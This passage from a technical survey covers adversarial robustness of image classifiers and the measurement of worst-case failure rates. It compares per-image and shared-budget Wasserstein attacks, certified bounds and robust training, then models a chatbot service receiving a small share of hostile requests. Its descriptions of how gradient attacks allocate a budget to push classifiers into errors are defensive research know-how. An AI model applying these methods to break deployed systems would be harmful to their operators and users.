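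The record has hardly changed since 2024. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) dates the newest model on RobustBench to that year, and *Lipschitz Thinking*, a survey from October 2026, still puts the record at about 74%. Training the leading network took 300 million synthetic images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. A scaling law fitted to such networks predicts that reaching the expected plateau near 90% would take about 10³⁰ operations. On ImageNet, a harder dataset where the usual limit is 4/255, the best figure in Bunzel's comparison is 62.12%.

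*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) comes close to the CIFAR-10 record, with 72.03%, using 50 million synthetic images. It also reports the same network's accuracy at a smaller limit, which gives three points on the curve P(D ≤ t):

| Limit per pixel | Accuracy | Share of images with D within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.13% | 4.87% |
| 2/255 | 91.74% | at least 8.26% |
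| 8/255 | 72.03% | at least 27.97% |

The measured share rises by about 1.7 percentage points per 1/255 up to the smaller limit and by about 3.3 points per 1/255 after it. So this network seems to have fewer images very close to the edge than a little further from it, perhaps because training pushed them away. The previous section's formula assumes inputs are spread evenly up to the edge, so it would not describe this network well.

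### From two accuracies to two bounds

When an attack succeeds, it proves that D ≤ ε for that image. When it fails, D may still be below ε, since a better attack might have found a failing point. A certificate settles the matter from the other side. A program called a verifier proves that no point within ε of the image fails, and hence that D > ε. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the network labels correctly and for which such a proof exists. Together the two measurements give

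1 − accuracy under attack ≤ P(D ≤ ε) ≤ 1 − certified accuracy

In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) report both accuracies for a network they trained to be easy to verify. They taught it to imitate a "teacher", a network with ordinary adversarial training, while keeping the verifier's bounds tight. Here are both accuracies at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, next to the RobustBench leader.

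| Network | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for verification | 36.69% | 35.84% | 63.31% to 64.16% |
| Its teacher | 41.99% | about 0% | 58.01% to about 100% |
| RobustBench leader | 73.71% | none reported | at least 26.29% |

For the network trained for verification, the bounds are less than one point apart, so we know its worst-case failure rate almost exactly. For the teacher, the bounds leave that rate largely unknown. Its near-zero certified accuracy means only that the verifier could not finish a proof, not that the teacher fails everywhere. Melis and colleagues tried ten images, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. De Palma tried 500 images on a similar teacher, with up to 600 seconds each, and also certified none.

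A better attack can raise the lower bound on a network's failure rate. A network called MeanSparse had 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, which would have put it first on RobustBench, but a stronger attack cut this to 73.10%, raising the lower bound from 24.72% to 26.90%. Bunzel's ImageNet figure comes from the same technique, tested only with AutoAttack, so it may also be too high.

Networks with tight bounds are currently much less accurate. In the comparison by Melis and colleagues, the highest certified accuracy at 8/255 is 40.39%, from a network called SortNet that labels only 54.84% of unaltered images correctly. An engineer has to choose between networks that provably withstand the attack on about two images in five and networks that appear, without proof, to withstand it on almost three in four.

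A certificate also holds only for its own ground distance, and a certified accuracy means little unless the distance and radius are given. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing* (2025) describes a network with 70.6% certified accuracy for changes of Euclidean length up to 36/255. Its accuracy is 21.0% when an attacker may change every pixel value by up to 8/255. A drop is expected, because such a change can be about twelve times as long in Euclidean terms.

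### Where a limit on every image fits badly

The order-infinity model overstates the damage when the attacker reaches only a few images. If the attacker alters 1% of the images, picked at random, the measured figures imply that the RobustBench leader fails on about 6.5% of all images instead of 26.3%. The ordinarily trained network fails on about 6.2%, even though it gets every attacked image wrong, because it makes fewer mistakes on the rest. It has the lower failure rate until the attacker reaches about 1.5% of the images. Below that level, anyone who chose between these two networks by their order-infinity failure rates would pick the worse one.

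The threat model leaves out attacks that make a large change in a small area. Kim and Kwon mention stickers that fool stop-sign recognition systems, and eyeglasses designed to evade face recognition. A sticker that turns a black pixel white changes it by 255/255, about 32 times the usual limit. Raising ε that far would be useless, because the attacker could then turn any image into any other.

A better remedy is to keep order infinity and change the ground distance, for example to the number of altered pixels. A 5-by-5 patch on a CIFAR-10 image then has size 25, out of 1,024 pixels. A limit of 25 on every image covers the patch, but it also covers 25 scattered pixels, which a sticker could not produce. The sticker is still a per-input attack, because a small sticker on one sign does not permit a larger one on the next.

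No useful per-input limit remains once an attacker can replace the whole image. There may still be a limit ρ on the share of images that the attacker can replace, and the Lévy-Prokhorov ball from the first section describes that case. The attacker uses the replacements on images that small changes cannot break. The worst-case failure rate is then

P(D ≤ ε) + ρ

up to a maximum of 100%. Kuhn and colleagues prove a general version for any loss, with the same number serving as both the distance and the share. For the RobustBench leader, letting the attacker replace 1% of the images raises the lower bound from 26.3% to 27.3%.

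## Image classifiers attacked with one budget shared across all images

An attacker with a shared budget can carry the unused part of one image's limit over to another, which the previous section's attacker could not do. This example adds a truck and a horse to the same cat and ship, and the radius is again 8/255. The classifier already gets the truck wrong, and it gets the cat wrong after a change of 3/255, the ship after 9/255 and the horse after 20/255.

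At order infinity the classifier fails on the truck and the cat, so its accuracy is 50%. At order 1 the attacker has a total of 32/255 for the four pictures, exactly enough for the cat, the ship and the horse, and accuracy falls to zero. At order 2 the squares of the changes, in units of 1/255, may add up to 4 × 8² = 256. The cat uses 9 and the ship 81, which leaves 166. Moving all of the horse's probability mass would take 400, so the attacker can move only 41.5% of it, and accuracy is 14.6%.

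To do this much damage, the attacker must change the cat by only 3/255, leave the truck alone, and use the rest of the budget on the ship and the horse. Changing the truck by 8/255 would waste a quarter of the order-2 budget. With a real network, the attacker doesn't know the distances in advance and has to search for them.

### Dividing the budget by steepness

Bai and colleagues published the first attack of this kind in 2023. It extends the usual gradient attack, which changes a picture in many small steps, in the direction that raises the loss fastest. The step length can be the same for every picture when each has its own limit, but an attacker with a shared budget also has to choose a length for each picture.

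Let g be the steepness of the loss at a picture, meaning how fast the loss rises per unit of ground distance. For a very small radius ε and an order p above 1, the best plan moves each picture by

ε · (g/G)^(1/(p−1)), where G = (E[g^q])^(1/q) and q = p/(p−1)

G is an average steepness over the whole test set, and the attack raises the average loss by about ε·G. At order 2 the exponent is 1, so each picture moves a distance proportional to its steepness. In a test set of two pictures with steepness 1 and 3, the pictures move 0.45ε and 1.34ε, and the mean squared distance is ε². As p grows, the exponent falls towards zero and the distance each picture moves approaches ε, as in the ordinary per-image attack. As p approaches 1, nearly the whole budget goes to the steepest picture.

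The choice of loss matters more here than in a per-image attack. Most attacks use cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. Cross-entropy keeps rising after an image is misclassified, so the attack keeps using budget on that image. Bai and colleagues therefore used a loss called ReDLR. It measures how far the correct label's score is above the next-highest score, relative to the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, and stays at zero once the image is misclassified. The gradient is then also zero, so the attack uses no more of the budget on that image.

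They ran the attack on leading RobustBench networks and averaged the accuracies. DLR in the table is the same loss without the flat part.

| Ground distance and radius | Order infinity, AutoAttack | Order 2, cross-entropy | Order 2, DLR | Order 2, ReDLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest pixel change, 8/255 | 57.66% | 61.32% | 79.00% | 45.46% |
| Euclidean length, 0.5 | 75.78% | 74.62% | 78.69% | 61.69% |

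The order-2 ball contains the per-image ball, so the true order-2 accuracy in the top row cannot be above the per-image result of 57.66%. The results of 61.32% and 79.00% therefore come from attacks that used their budget poorly. With ReDLR, accuracy drops to 45.46%, about 12 points below the per-image result.

Even with ReDLR, the attacker wastes some of the budget. Steepness is only a rough guide to distance, and the formula moves every correctly classified picture, including those that never become errors. For example, moving the horse by 15/255 would use 225 of the 256 units, and the classifier would still get the horse right.

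### Finding the errors first and paying for them afterwards

Le and colleagues separate finding errors from allocating the shared budget. The October 2026 version of their method starts from each correctly classified image and moves towards the labels that the network ranks next: three on CIFAR-10, five on CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 labels) and ten on ImageNet. Each step is a quarter of the radius long and follows the direction that most quickly raises the rival label's score relative to the correct label's. The search stops after at most 16 steps, which add up to four times the radius.

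When the walk reaches an error, the search halves eight times the gap between that point and the last correct one, to find an error closer to the original image. It keeps the nearest error found for any of the rival labels.

A linear program then sets how much of each picture's probability to move to its error under the shared budget. When the aim is to cause failures, this amounts to the greedy filling from the worked calculation, using the distances found instead of the true ones. At order infinity the pictures don't share a budget, so the program handles each one separately.

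The linear program can also use errors found by other attacks, which helps show where the improvement comes from. On a ResNet-18, a small standard network, Bai and colleagues' attack leaves an order-2 accuracy of 46.71% on CIFAR-10. Le and colleagues ran that attack at the normal radius and at four times the radius, pulled the misclassified images back towards the originals, and used the linear program to divide the budget among the images. This lowered accuracy to 31.42%, and using their own search instead lowered it to 25.19%. About 15 of the 21.5 points of improvement therefore did not require a new search method.

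Moving misclassified images back toward their originals strengthens an attack mainly when the budget is shared. Across four older attacks and three datasets, it lowered average accuracy by 3 to 20 points at orders 1 and 2. At order infinity, where each image has its own limit, a shorter move on one image doesn't allow a longer move on another, and accuracy fell by at most 0.03 points for three of the attacks and by 1 to 2 points for the fourth.

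### The same radius at three orders

The table gives the lowest accuracy that any tested attack reached, for one ResNet-18 on each dataset. The ground distance is the largest change to any pixel.

| Dataset and radius | No attack | Order infinity | Order 2 | Order 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 84.59% | 55.54% | 25.19% | 12.89% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 65.45% | 27.68% | 4.09% | 0.00% |
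| ImageNet, 4/255 | 52.92% | 25.26% | 2.65% | 0.00% |

The RobustBench leader from the previous section does better but follows the same pattern. It labels 73.71% of images correctly at order infinity, 42.57% at order 2 and 28.53% at order 1. The ordinarily trained network labels none correctly at any of the three orders.

These attacks lowered accuracy by changing many images slightly, rather than a few beyond recognition. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, the order-2 attack makes the network fail on a further 59.4% of the images. The mean square change over all images is at most (8/255)², so the root mean square change to those that newly fail is at most (8/255)/√0.594, or about 10.4/255. The search limits the change to any one image to 32/255. Most of the extra failures therefore come from images that the network misclassifies after a change only a little larger than the usual limit.

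As with per-image attacks, the measured figures are only upper limits on robust accuracy. At order infinity, the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 keeps 58.54% accuracy under Le and colleagues' own search but 55.54% under AutoAttack. The search therefore misses errors within 8/255 for at least 3% of the images, and finding them would probably lower the order-2 figure too. At order 1, the search leaves 2.03% accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 1.30% on ImageNet, while the linear program reaches zero using errors found by the older attack. This may be because the older attack, run with a larger budget, can move single images further than 32/255.

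Bai and colleagues proposed a fast lower estimate of accuracy under attack, which compares the rise in the worst-case average loss with the gap between the average loss on misclassified images and on all images. It takes about a second for a batch of 100 images, compared with 3 to 40 minutes for AutoAttack. But the estimate holds only for small radii. At radius 8/255 and order infinity, it was higher than the measured accuracy for some networks, so it is not a certificate.

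Per-image certificates do give a valid bound at a smaller radius. Suppose a verifier has proved that a share C of the images has no error within a distance r. At order p, the attacker can move at most (ε/r)ᵖ of the probability further than r, so robust accuracy is at least

C − (ε/r)ᵖ

The network in the previous section has 35.84% certified accuracy at 8/255. For a shared radius of 2/255, its robust accuracy is therefore at least 29.6% at order 2 and 10.8% at order 1. For a shared radius of 8/255, the bound is negative and therefore uninformative.

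The order can also change which real network looks best. A network that Xu and colleagues trained in 2023 has 65.84% accuracy at order infinity, where five of the other CIFAR-10 networks in the comparison do better. At order 2 it has 40.76%, second only to the RobustBench leader, and it is also second at order 1. Beyond 8/255, its errors seem to lie further from the original images than those of the other networks, which a leaderboard with a fixed per-image limit doesn't measure.

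### A loss that can rank networks backwards

Engineers use cross-entropy because a failure count jumps from 0 to 1 and has no useful gradient. However, a network with a lower worst-case cross-entropy does not always have a lower worst-case failure rate. Le and colleagues proved that a lower worst-case loss guarantees a lower worst-case failure rate only if the loss is a positive multiple of the failure count, plus perhaps a constant for each label. Cross-entropy does not meet this condition, because it distinguishes between a confident correct answer and a hesitant one.

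A numerical version of the proof shows how large the disagreement can be. There are two labels, and every input starts at the same point. Classifier A is almost certain of the correct label everywhere except at one other point, where it gives the correct label a probability of 49% and so fails. The adversary can move at most 90% of the input probability to that point, which at order 2 means the point is 1.05ε away. Classifier B gives the correct label a probability of 51% everywhere, so it never fails.

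| | Worst-case failure rate | Worst-case cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 90% | 0.9 × 0.713 = 0.64 |
| Classifier B | 0% | 0.67 |

A is the better classifier by cross-entropy. Le and colleagues prove that the difference in failure rates can be arbitrarily close to 100% for Wasserstein distances of every order. More labels allow more such cases, because the cross-entropies of correct and wrong answers can overlap more. With ten labels, a correct answer can have a cross-entropy of almost 2.30 and a wrong one as little as 0.69.

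A wrong answer has a cross-entropy loss of at least 0.69, so the worst-case failure rate is at most the worst-case cross-entropy divided by 0.69. For classifier B this gives a limit of 97%, although B never fails.

The effect also occurs in trained networks. Le and colleagues compared the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with eight other networks, one of which had both higher accuracy under attack and higher cross-entropy than the ResNet-18 at all three orders. Eight comparisons are too few to estimate how common the problem is, but one case is reason enough to measure failures directly when comparing networks.

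### Training against a shared budget

*Distributionally Robust Deep Learning as a Generalization of Adversarial Training* (Staib and Jegelka, 2017) proved that the worst average loss in a Wasserstein ball of any order is at least as high as the loss under a per-image attack with the same radius. A network with a low worst-case loss at order 2 therefore has a loss at least as low under per-image attacks of that radius.

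The training method starts each training image with an allowance of 0.1. For each batch, it pools the allowances, searches within that total for the changes that raise the batch's loss most, and sets each image's new allowance to the distance it moved. Allowance can move only between images in the same batch, but the batches are random, so the budget can spread through the whole training set.

Staib and Jegelka tried this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, at orders 2, 3, 4 and 7. As the order rises, the histogram of learned allowances narrows around 0.1, the allowance every image has in per-image training. This is expected of a high finite order.

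Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, replaced the budget with a price. For each training image x, their method looks for the altered image z that maximizes

ℓ(z) − γ‖z − x‖²

Here ℓ is the loss and γ is the penalty per unit of squared distance. If the loss has steepness g near x, a move of length r gains about g·r − γr² after the penalty, which is largest at r = g/(2γ). The distance is again proportional to the steepness, as in Bai and colleagues' order-2 attack. The penalty lets the method treat each image separately, without tracking how much of the budget has been used, but one cannot fix the radius in advance. The radius is the root mean square distance that the images end up moving.

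If the loss is smooth and the penalty γ is large enough, the expression has a single peak, so gradient ascent finds the true worst case. Sinha and colleagues can then certify an upper bound on the worst-case average loss at any radius ε. The bound is γε² plus the average of the maximized expression, plus an allowance for having only a sample of the data. This is the dual bound from the worked calculation, with a general loss in place of the failure count. They warn that the sampling allowance may be too large for security-critical use. The certificate bounds the average loss, not the failure rate, so a network with a better certificate may still fail more often.

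*Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues, 2026) argues that the condition is very hard to meet for a deep network unless the adversary is weak. The penalty for altering images must exceed a threshold that depends on how sharply the loss can curve, which is hard even to bound. When the penalty is above that threshold, altered images stay so close to the originals that the method is nearly the same as ordinary training. The condition held for 98% of the training images in the MNIST experiment by Sinha and colleagues, but that experiment used a small network on an easy task.

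With a lower penalty on squared distance, the expression has several peaks, and a search from each image may stop at a poor one. Two images may then end up at points that they could swap to produce the same altered images with less total squared distance. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues propose two remedies. One lets each image jump to any point that the search has found for another image in its batch. The other uses a second network to generate all the moves as the gradient of a convex function, which ensures that no swap can reduce the total squared distance.

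### Fine-tuning networks that already resist per-image attacks

In *Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks*, Bai and colleagues trained against a fixed order-2 radius of 8/255. The main difficulty is that each image's share of the budget depends on G, the average steepness over the whole training set, which changes as the network trains. They estimated G from a random tenth of the training images and gave each batch a budget in proportion to its steepness.

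Five RobustBench networks that already resisted per-image attacks were each trained further, for up to 20 passes over 40,000 original CIFAR-10 images. The table names each network after the researchers who first trained it and gives its accuracy before and after the extra training.

| Starting network | Extra data in its first training | No attack | Order infinity | Order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
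| Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2019 | none | 84.92% → 83.71% | 57.05% → 59.99% | 42.99% → 50.53% |
| Chen and Lee, 2024 | none | 86.54% → 85.44% | 60.14% → 62.12% | 43.76% → 53.42% |
| Gowal and colleagues, 2020 | external photographs | 89.48% → 85.93% | 66.44% → 63.39% | 50.99% → 52.14% |
| Cui and colleagues, 2023 | 20 million synthetic images | 92.16% → 88.88% | 70.92% → 68.71% | 53.16% → 58.02% |
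| Wang and colleagues, 2023 | 20 million synthetic images | 92.44% → 91.45% | 70.62% → 69.19% | 52.14% → 55.93% |

Order-2 accuracy rose for every network, by 1.15 to 9.66 points. Order-infinity accuracy rose by 2 to 3 points for the two networks without extra data and fell by 1.4 to 3 points for the others. It probably fell because the fine-tuning used only the original images, so these networks lost part of what they had learned from much larger collections.

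These gains may not hold under a stronger attack. The order-2 figures come from a 20-step version of the 2023 gradient attack. Le and colleagues used a stronger attack on the original versions of the last two networks and found order-2 accuracies of 35.17% and 34.73%, about 18 and 17 points below the starting figures in the table. Fine-tuning raised accuracy by much less than that. It may have moved the networks' errors further from the unaltered images, or it may only have made those errors harder for the 20-step attack to find. Running the stronger attack on the fine-tuned networks would help show which happened.

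### Whether protection carries over

Training against per-image attacks gives some protection against a shared budget. At order 2, the RobustBench leader keeps 42.57% accuracy, while the ordinarily trained network falls to zero. But this protection is not guaranteed, because order infinity does not measure how far beyond the limit the errors lie, as in the worked calculation. Per-image training therefore does little to reward pushing them further away.

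In the other direction there is a guarantee, from Staib and Jegelka's proposition, but it concerns a loss that the network has actually achieved. It doesn't follow that order-2 training gives the best protection against per-image attacks, and the experiments disagree about whether it does:

- On MNIST, Staib and Jegelka found that training with a multi-step per-image attack worked best against per-image attacks. They suggest that their method may not have found the worst shifts, or that the network gave up some per-image protection to resist a stronger adversary.
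- Sinha and colleagues, also on MNIST, found that their method matched or beat per-image training against small changes and did worse against large ones.
- On CIFAR-10, with a Euclidean limit of 0.5 on each image, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues measured 50.26% accuracy under AutoAttack after per-image training and 57.71% after order-2 training with the convex-function method.

In the CIFAR-10 experiment, a network given order-2 training with a simple search from each image reached only 48.86%. This training had the same aim as the convex-function method, so the difference came from the quality of the search. Neither network is close to the state of the art. The RobustBench networks in Bai and colleagues' 2023 test averaged 75.78% at the same limit, and Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues deliberately left out the extra techniques that the best networks use.

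### Would anyone pool a budget over a test set?

It is hard to name an attacker who would share one budget across all images. People judge images one at a time, so a limit on visible change applies to each image separately. The attacker would also need the whole test set in advance, because the best change to one image depends on how much of the budget the others need. If the threat is a person altering images, the order-2 figure of 25.19% for the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 overstates the danger, and 55.54% is the relevant figure.

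Bai and colleagues also connect the Wasserstein ball to what economists call Knightian uncertainty, where nobody knows which probabilities apply. A test set is only a sample, and the images a classifier is given later may follow a somewhat different distribution. On this reading, the ball is the set of distributions that the real one might be, rather than the set an attacker could produce within a budget. A ball of finite order includes some plausible distributions that order infinity leaves out.

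For example, suppose half of all bird photographs show the bird in flight, but by chance only 49% of those in the test set do. To turn the test set into the real distribution, 1% of the bird photographs have to move from "perched" to "in flight". As with the 100 dots in the first section, the order-1 distance is small, but the order-infinity distance is as large as the whole gap between the two kinds of photograph. A per-image limit large enough to cover that gap would let the adversary turn any picture into any other with the same label.

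This is a good argument for a finite order, but it doesn't justify a radius of 8/255, which engineers chose as a limit on changes to single pictures. The theory is little help in choosing a radius. Bai and colleagues cite a general result that the expected distance between a sample of N images and the true distribution is at most a constant times N^(−1/n), where n is the number of values in an image. For CIFAR-10, n is 3,072, so going from one image to 50,000 lowers the bound by less than 0.4%. They also cite later bounds that don't depend on n, but these require a loss that changes at a limited rate, and a count of failures changes in sudden jumps.

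Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues also tested directly whether order-2 training helps with shifts that no attacker designed. They ran their networks on CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2, two separate test sets with the same labels as CIFAR-10, and on CIFAR-10 images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and simulated weather.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | CIFAR-10.2 | Corrupted, average | Corrupted, most severe |
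|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.12% | 87.12% | 83.14% | 81.92% | 68.41% |
| Per-image attacks | 90.05% | 80.28% | 76.81% | 79.89% | 70.12% |
| Order 2, simple search | 90.08% | 80.27% | 76.16% | 79.20% | 69.74% |
| Order 2, shared search points | 91.39% | 82.23% | 78.45% | 83.23% | 74.51% |
| Order 2, convex function | 91.41% | 82.56% | 80.12% | 82.77% | 73.95% |

On the two separate test sets, ordinary training beats every robust method by at least 3 points. On corrupted images, the two improved order-2 methods do best, leading by about 1 point on average and by 5 to 6 points at the most severe level. Order-2 training with a simple search does no better than per-image training on any of these shifts, so a shared budget alone doesn't explain the gains. These results favor ordinary training for new photographs of the same kind, but they give some reason to train at order 2 with one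 of the better searches if heavy noise or blur is likely.

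## An online service in which a small share of requests is hostile

Most people who use a chatbot send it ordinary requests, but a few try to make it fail. Suppose that attackers send a share α of the requests and can change each of theirs by up to r, and that nobody changes the rest. The limit on distance applies to each input separately, as it does for a single altered image, but here most inputs are unchanged.

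Suppose also that attackers do not choose whose request they start from, so their starting points follow the same reference distribution P as everyone else's. An ordinary request fails with probability P(D = 0). A hostile one fails if there is a failing request within r of its starting point, which has probability P(D ≤ r). The failure rate is therefore

(1 − α) P(D = 0) + α P(D ≤ r)

The second term is the order-infinity result for image classifiers, applied to the hostile requests alone.

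Suppose α = 0.001, r = 1 and P(D ≤ t) = 0.1t for t up to 1. Then no request fails without an attack, and one request in ten has a failing request within an attacker's reach. Out of a million requests, 1,000 are hostile and about 100 of those fail, so the failure rate is 0.01%.

### The smallest Wasserstein balls that cover the attack

A Wasserstein ball gives a valid bound here only if it contains the distribution that the attackers create. One transport plan leaves every ordinary request in place and moves each hostile one from its starting point to its altered version. A share α of the probability moves, and none of it moves further than r, so the average of distance to the power p is at most αrᵖ. Taking the p-th root gives

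Wₚ ≤ α^(1/p) r

At order infinity the exponent is zero, so the bound is r, however few attackers there are. If we know only α and r, these bounds are the smallest radii guaranteed to be large enough, because all the requests might start at one point and all the attackers might move the full distance r. The cut-off formula from the worked calculation then gives the worst-case failure rates.

| Order | Radius | Adversary moves every request within | Worst-case failure rate | Failures per million requests |
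|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.14 | 1.4% | about 14,100 |
| 2 | 0.032 | 0.31 | 3.1% | about 31,100 |
| Infinity | 1 | 1 | 10% | 100,000 |

The true number of failures is 100. When ordinary requests never fail, there can be at most 1,000 failures, one for each hostile request. Every figure in the last column is far above that limit.

Order 1 gives the lowest rate here, although it gives the highest when every order has the same radius. The radii differ here because each must cover the same attack. A budget that covers one move of length 1 also covers ten moves of length 0.1 at order 1, a hundred at order 2, and any number at order infinity. A higher order therefore lets the adversary make more short moves with a budget meant for a few long ones.

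### Where the excess comes from

Part of the excess comes from the adversary's freedom to choose which requests to alter. Suppose it could choose only 1,000 requests in a million and alter each by at most 1. It would pick from the 100,000 that are within 1 of a failing request, and all 1,000 would fail. The failure rate would be 0.1%, ten times the true rate. Real attackers in this model start from random requests, and nine out of ten of those are more than 1 away from any failing request.

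The rest of the increase comes from dividing the budget among more, shorter moves. At order 1, the adversary replaces 1,000 moves of length 1 with about 14,100 moves averaging 0.07 in length, which raises the rate by another factor of 14.

A smaller radius reduces the overestimate. An efficient attacker would move a request only as far as the nearest failing one, and would leave it unchanged if no failing one were within reach. An attack causing the same 100 failures then fits in a ball of radius 0.00005 at order 1 or 0.0058 at order 2, and the worst-case rates drop to 0.32% and 1%, which are still 32 and 100 times too high. We also couldn't set this radius in advance, because it depends on the distances to failure, and it wouldn't cover an attacker who moved requests further than necessary.

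The order-1 ball overestimates the failure rate by a larger factor as attackers become rarer, because the true rate is proportional to α and the order-1 rate in the table is proportional to √α. If only one request in 100,000 is hostile, the true rate is 0.0001% and the order-1 ball gives 0.14%, about 1,400 times as high.

### Limiting only the share

In a total variation ball of radius α, the adversary may move a share α of the requests any distance. If a failing request exists, the worst-case failure rate is P(D = 0) + α, capped at 100%. In the example this rate is 0.1%, the same as if every hostile request succeeded.

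Kuhn and colleagues give the worst case for any loss, which matters when some failures are much more harmful than others. The adversary moves the share α of requests with the lowest loss to the point with the highest loss. The worst-case average loss is therefore α times the highest possible loss, plus 1 − α times the average loss over the remaining requests. If the worst failure has a loss of 1,000 and ordinary requests have a loss of zero, a hostile share of 0.1% raises the average loss per request by 1, an increase that a low failure rate can hide.

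In Huber's contamination model, from robust statistics, a fixed fraction of the data comes from an arbitrary distribution. The attackers in our service are a special case, because their requests come from a distribution within order-infinity distance r of P. With no limit on r, Huber's model gives a worst-case failure rate of (1 − α)P(D = 0) + α. This is slightly below the total variation rate, because attackers who replace requests at random sometimes replace one that would have failed anyway. If 5% of ordinary requests fail and 0.1% of requests are hostile, the rate is 5.095% under Huber's model and 5.1% under total variation.

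Kuhn and colleagues note that most of the literature on total variation uses a restricted ball, which allows only inputs that the reference distribution could already produce. The adversary can make some test requests more common but can't write a new one. If no test request fails, the restricted worst-case failure rate is zero for any share α, so it is useless for assessing attackers who write their own requests. Birrell and Shen (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, make the same objection to information divergences, which compare only how likely each input is under two distributions. They study balls in which the adversary can both move inputs and change how common they are. A ball that allows only reweighting may still suit a change in who uses a system.

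### Limiting share and distance separately

For the Lévy-Prokhorov ball, with a distance limit ε and a share ρ that may move anywhere, the worst-case failure rate is P(D ≤ ε) + ρ, as it was for replaced images. A result in Kuhn and colleagues' survey gives a short proof that the rate can be no higher. For any distribution Q in the ball and any set of inputs B,

Q(B) ≤ P(inputs within ε of B) + ρ

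If B is the failure region, the inputs within ε of it are those with D ≤ ε.

The distance limit ε should describe how much ordinary requests vary, for instance through typing errors. If that variation is at most 0.01, the worst-case rate in the example is 0.1% + 0.1% = 0.2%. With ρ = α, setting ε = r gives 10.1%, which is even worse than order infinity, because every ordinary request may then move as far as a hostile one.

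The two limits also need to be separate numbers. In the version that uses one number for both, a radius of 0.001 covers the attack and gives a rate of 0.11%. But if we measure distance in units a thousand times larger, r becomes 0.001, and the same radius lets every request move as far as an attacker could. The rate rises to 10.1%, although the service hasn't changed.

The formula for the Lévy-Prokhorov ball allows the adversary to choose which inputs to replace. Aolaritei and colleagues make this explicit with a random switch that determines whether each input is changed slightly or replaced, and that may depend on the input. In our service the switch is independent of the request, which lowers the worst-case rate to (1 − ρ)P(D ≤ ε) + ρ. The reduction is small when few requests are close to failure.

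Aolaritei and colleagues use the ball for conformal prediction, a method that outputs a set of labels instead of a single one and aims to include the correct label with a chosen probability, say 90%. The method scores each label by how badly it fits the input. It then finds the threshold that 90% of the correct labels' scores fall below on a calibration set with known answers. For a new input, it outputs every label whose score is below the threshold.

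Here a failure is a correct label whose score is above the threshold q, so the distance to failure is q minus the score. If F(q) is the share of correct labels with scores up to q, the worst-case probability of including the correct label is

F(q − ε) − ρ

This is one minus the failure rate for the Lévy-Prokhorov ball. To keep a 90% guarantee when 1% of inputs may be hostile, one takes the threshold for 91% and adds ε. There is also a small correction for the size of the calibration set. If 10% or more of inputs may be hostile, no finite threshold is guaranteed to work, because the scores of all the hostile inputs might be above it. *When Environments Shift* (2026) applies the same two adjustments to safe planning.

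The theory requires ε in units of the score, so using it also requires a limit k on how much the score changes per unit of change in the input. Aolaritei and colleagues tested the method on MNIST and ImageNet by adding noise to every test image and mislabeling up to 5% of them. Standard conformal prediction included the correct label less often as the noise and mislabeling increased, while the adjusted method included it at least 90% of the time. But they set k = 2 because it worked in practice and an estimated limit was too loose, so the tests support the method but don't confirm that the guarantee applied.

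They also tried iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs in which the test images come from cameras in new places. The smallest label sets that reached 90% contained about 7 of the 182 possible labels. The researchers found these sets by trying many values of ε and ρ on the shifted test images. An operator who has to choose both values before the shift would probably do worse, and the researchers leave estimating ε and ρ to future work.

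### Adding a hostile share to a shared budget

A third option gives the ordinary inputs a shared budget and lets a small share move anywhere. Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee built such a set in *Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO* (2023), using a distance that drops the share α of the probability that has to move farthest and takes the Wasserstein distance for the rest. *Outlier-Robust Optimal Transport* (2021) had derived an earlier version of this distance from Huber's model. In our service, none of the requests that remain after dropping the hostile ones has moved, so the outlier-robust distance is zero at every finite order.

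The worst-case failure rate for this set is the ordinary Wasserstein rate plus α, again capped at 100%. Suppose ordinary requests vary by 0.0001 on average. The order-1 ball of that radius gives a worst-case failure rate of 0.45%, and a hostile share of 0.1% raises it to 0.55%. Nietert and colleagues also require the distribution to satisfy a condition such as bounded variance, which can only lower the rate.

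The method was designed for a different problem, in which the training data already contain outliers. Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, argue that the set fits better when the training data are clean and the outliers arrive later. They prove that as the Wasserstein radius shrinks to zero, the method reduces to minimizing a variant of the average loss over the worst part of the data, so it gives outliers extra weight if they have high losses. This caution is reasonable for a service tested on clean requests and attacked afterwards.

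Test requests drawn from the service's own logs will include some hostile ones. This does little harm to a simple failure rate, because replacing 0.1% of the requests can change the rate by at most 0.1 percentage points. It can do much more harm in training, where a few extreme inputs may skew the whole model. Li and colleagues therefore use robust statistics to limit the influence of corrupted training data, and separately use an order-1 ball to prepare for later shifts.

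The two approaches also differ in how their error grows with d, the number of values in an input. For data with bounded variance, the order-1 bound in Nietert and colleagues contains a term proportional to √(dα), where α is the hostile share. With 1,000 values and a hostile share of 0.1%, √(dα) is 1, as large as the effect of moving all the data by one standard deviation. Nietert and colleagues can replace d with a smaller number if the loss depends on only a few combinations of the values. The error in Li and colleagues' method grows with √α and does not depend directly on d. However, their result covers only linear models with a convex loss, and neither result gives a useful guarantee for a chatbot.

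### Whether a distance between texts gives r a meaning

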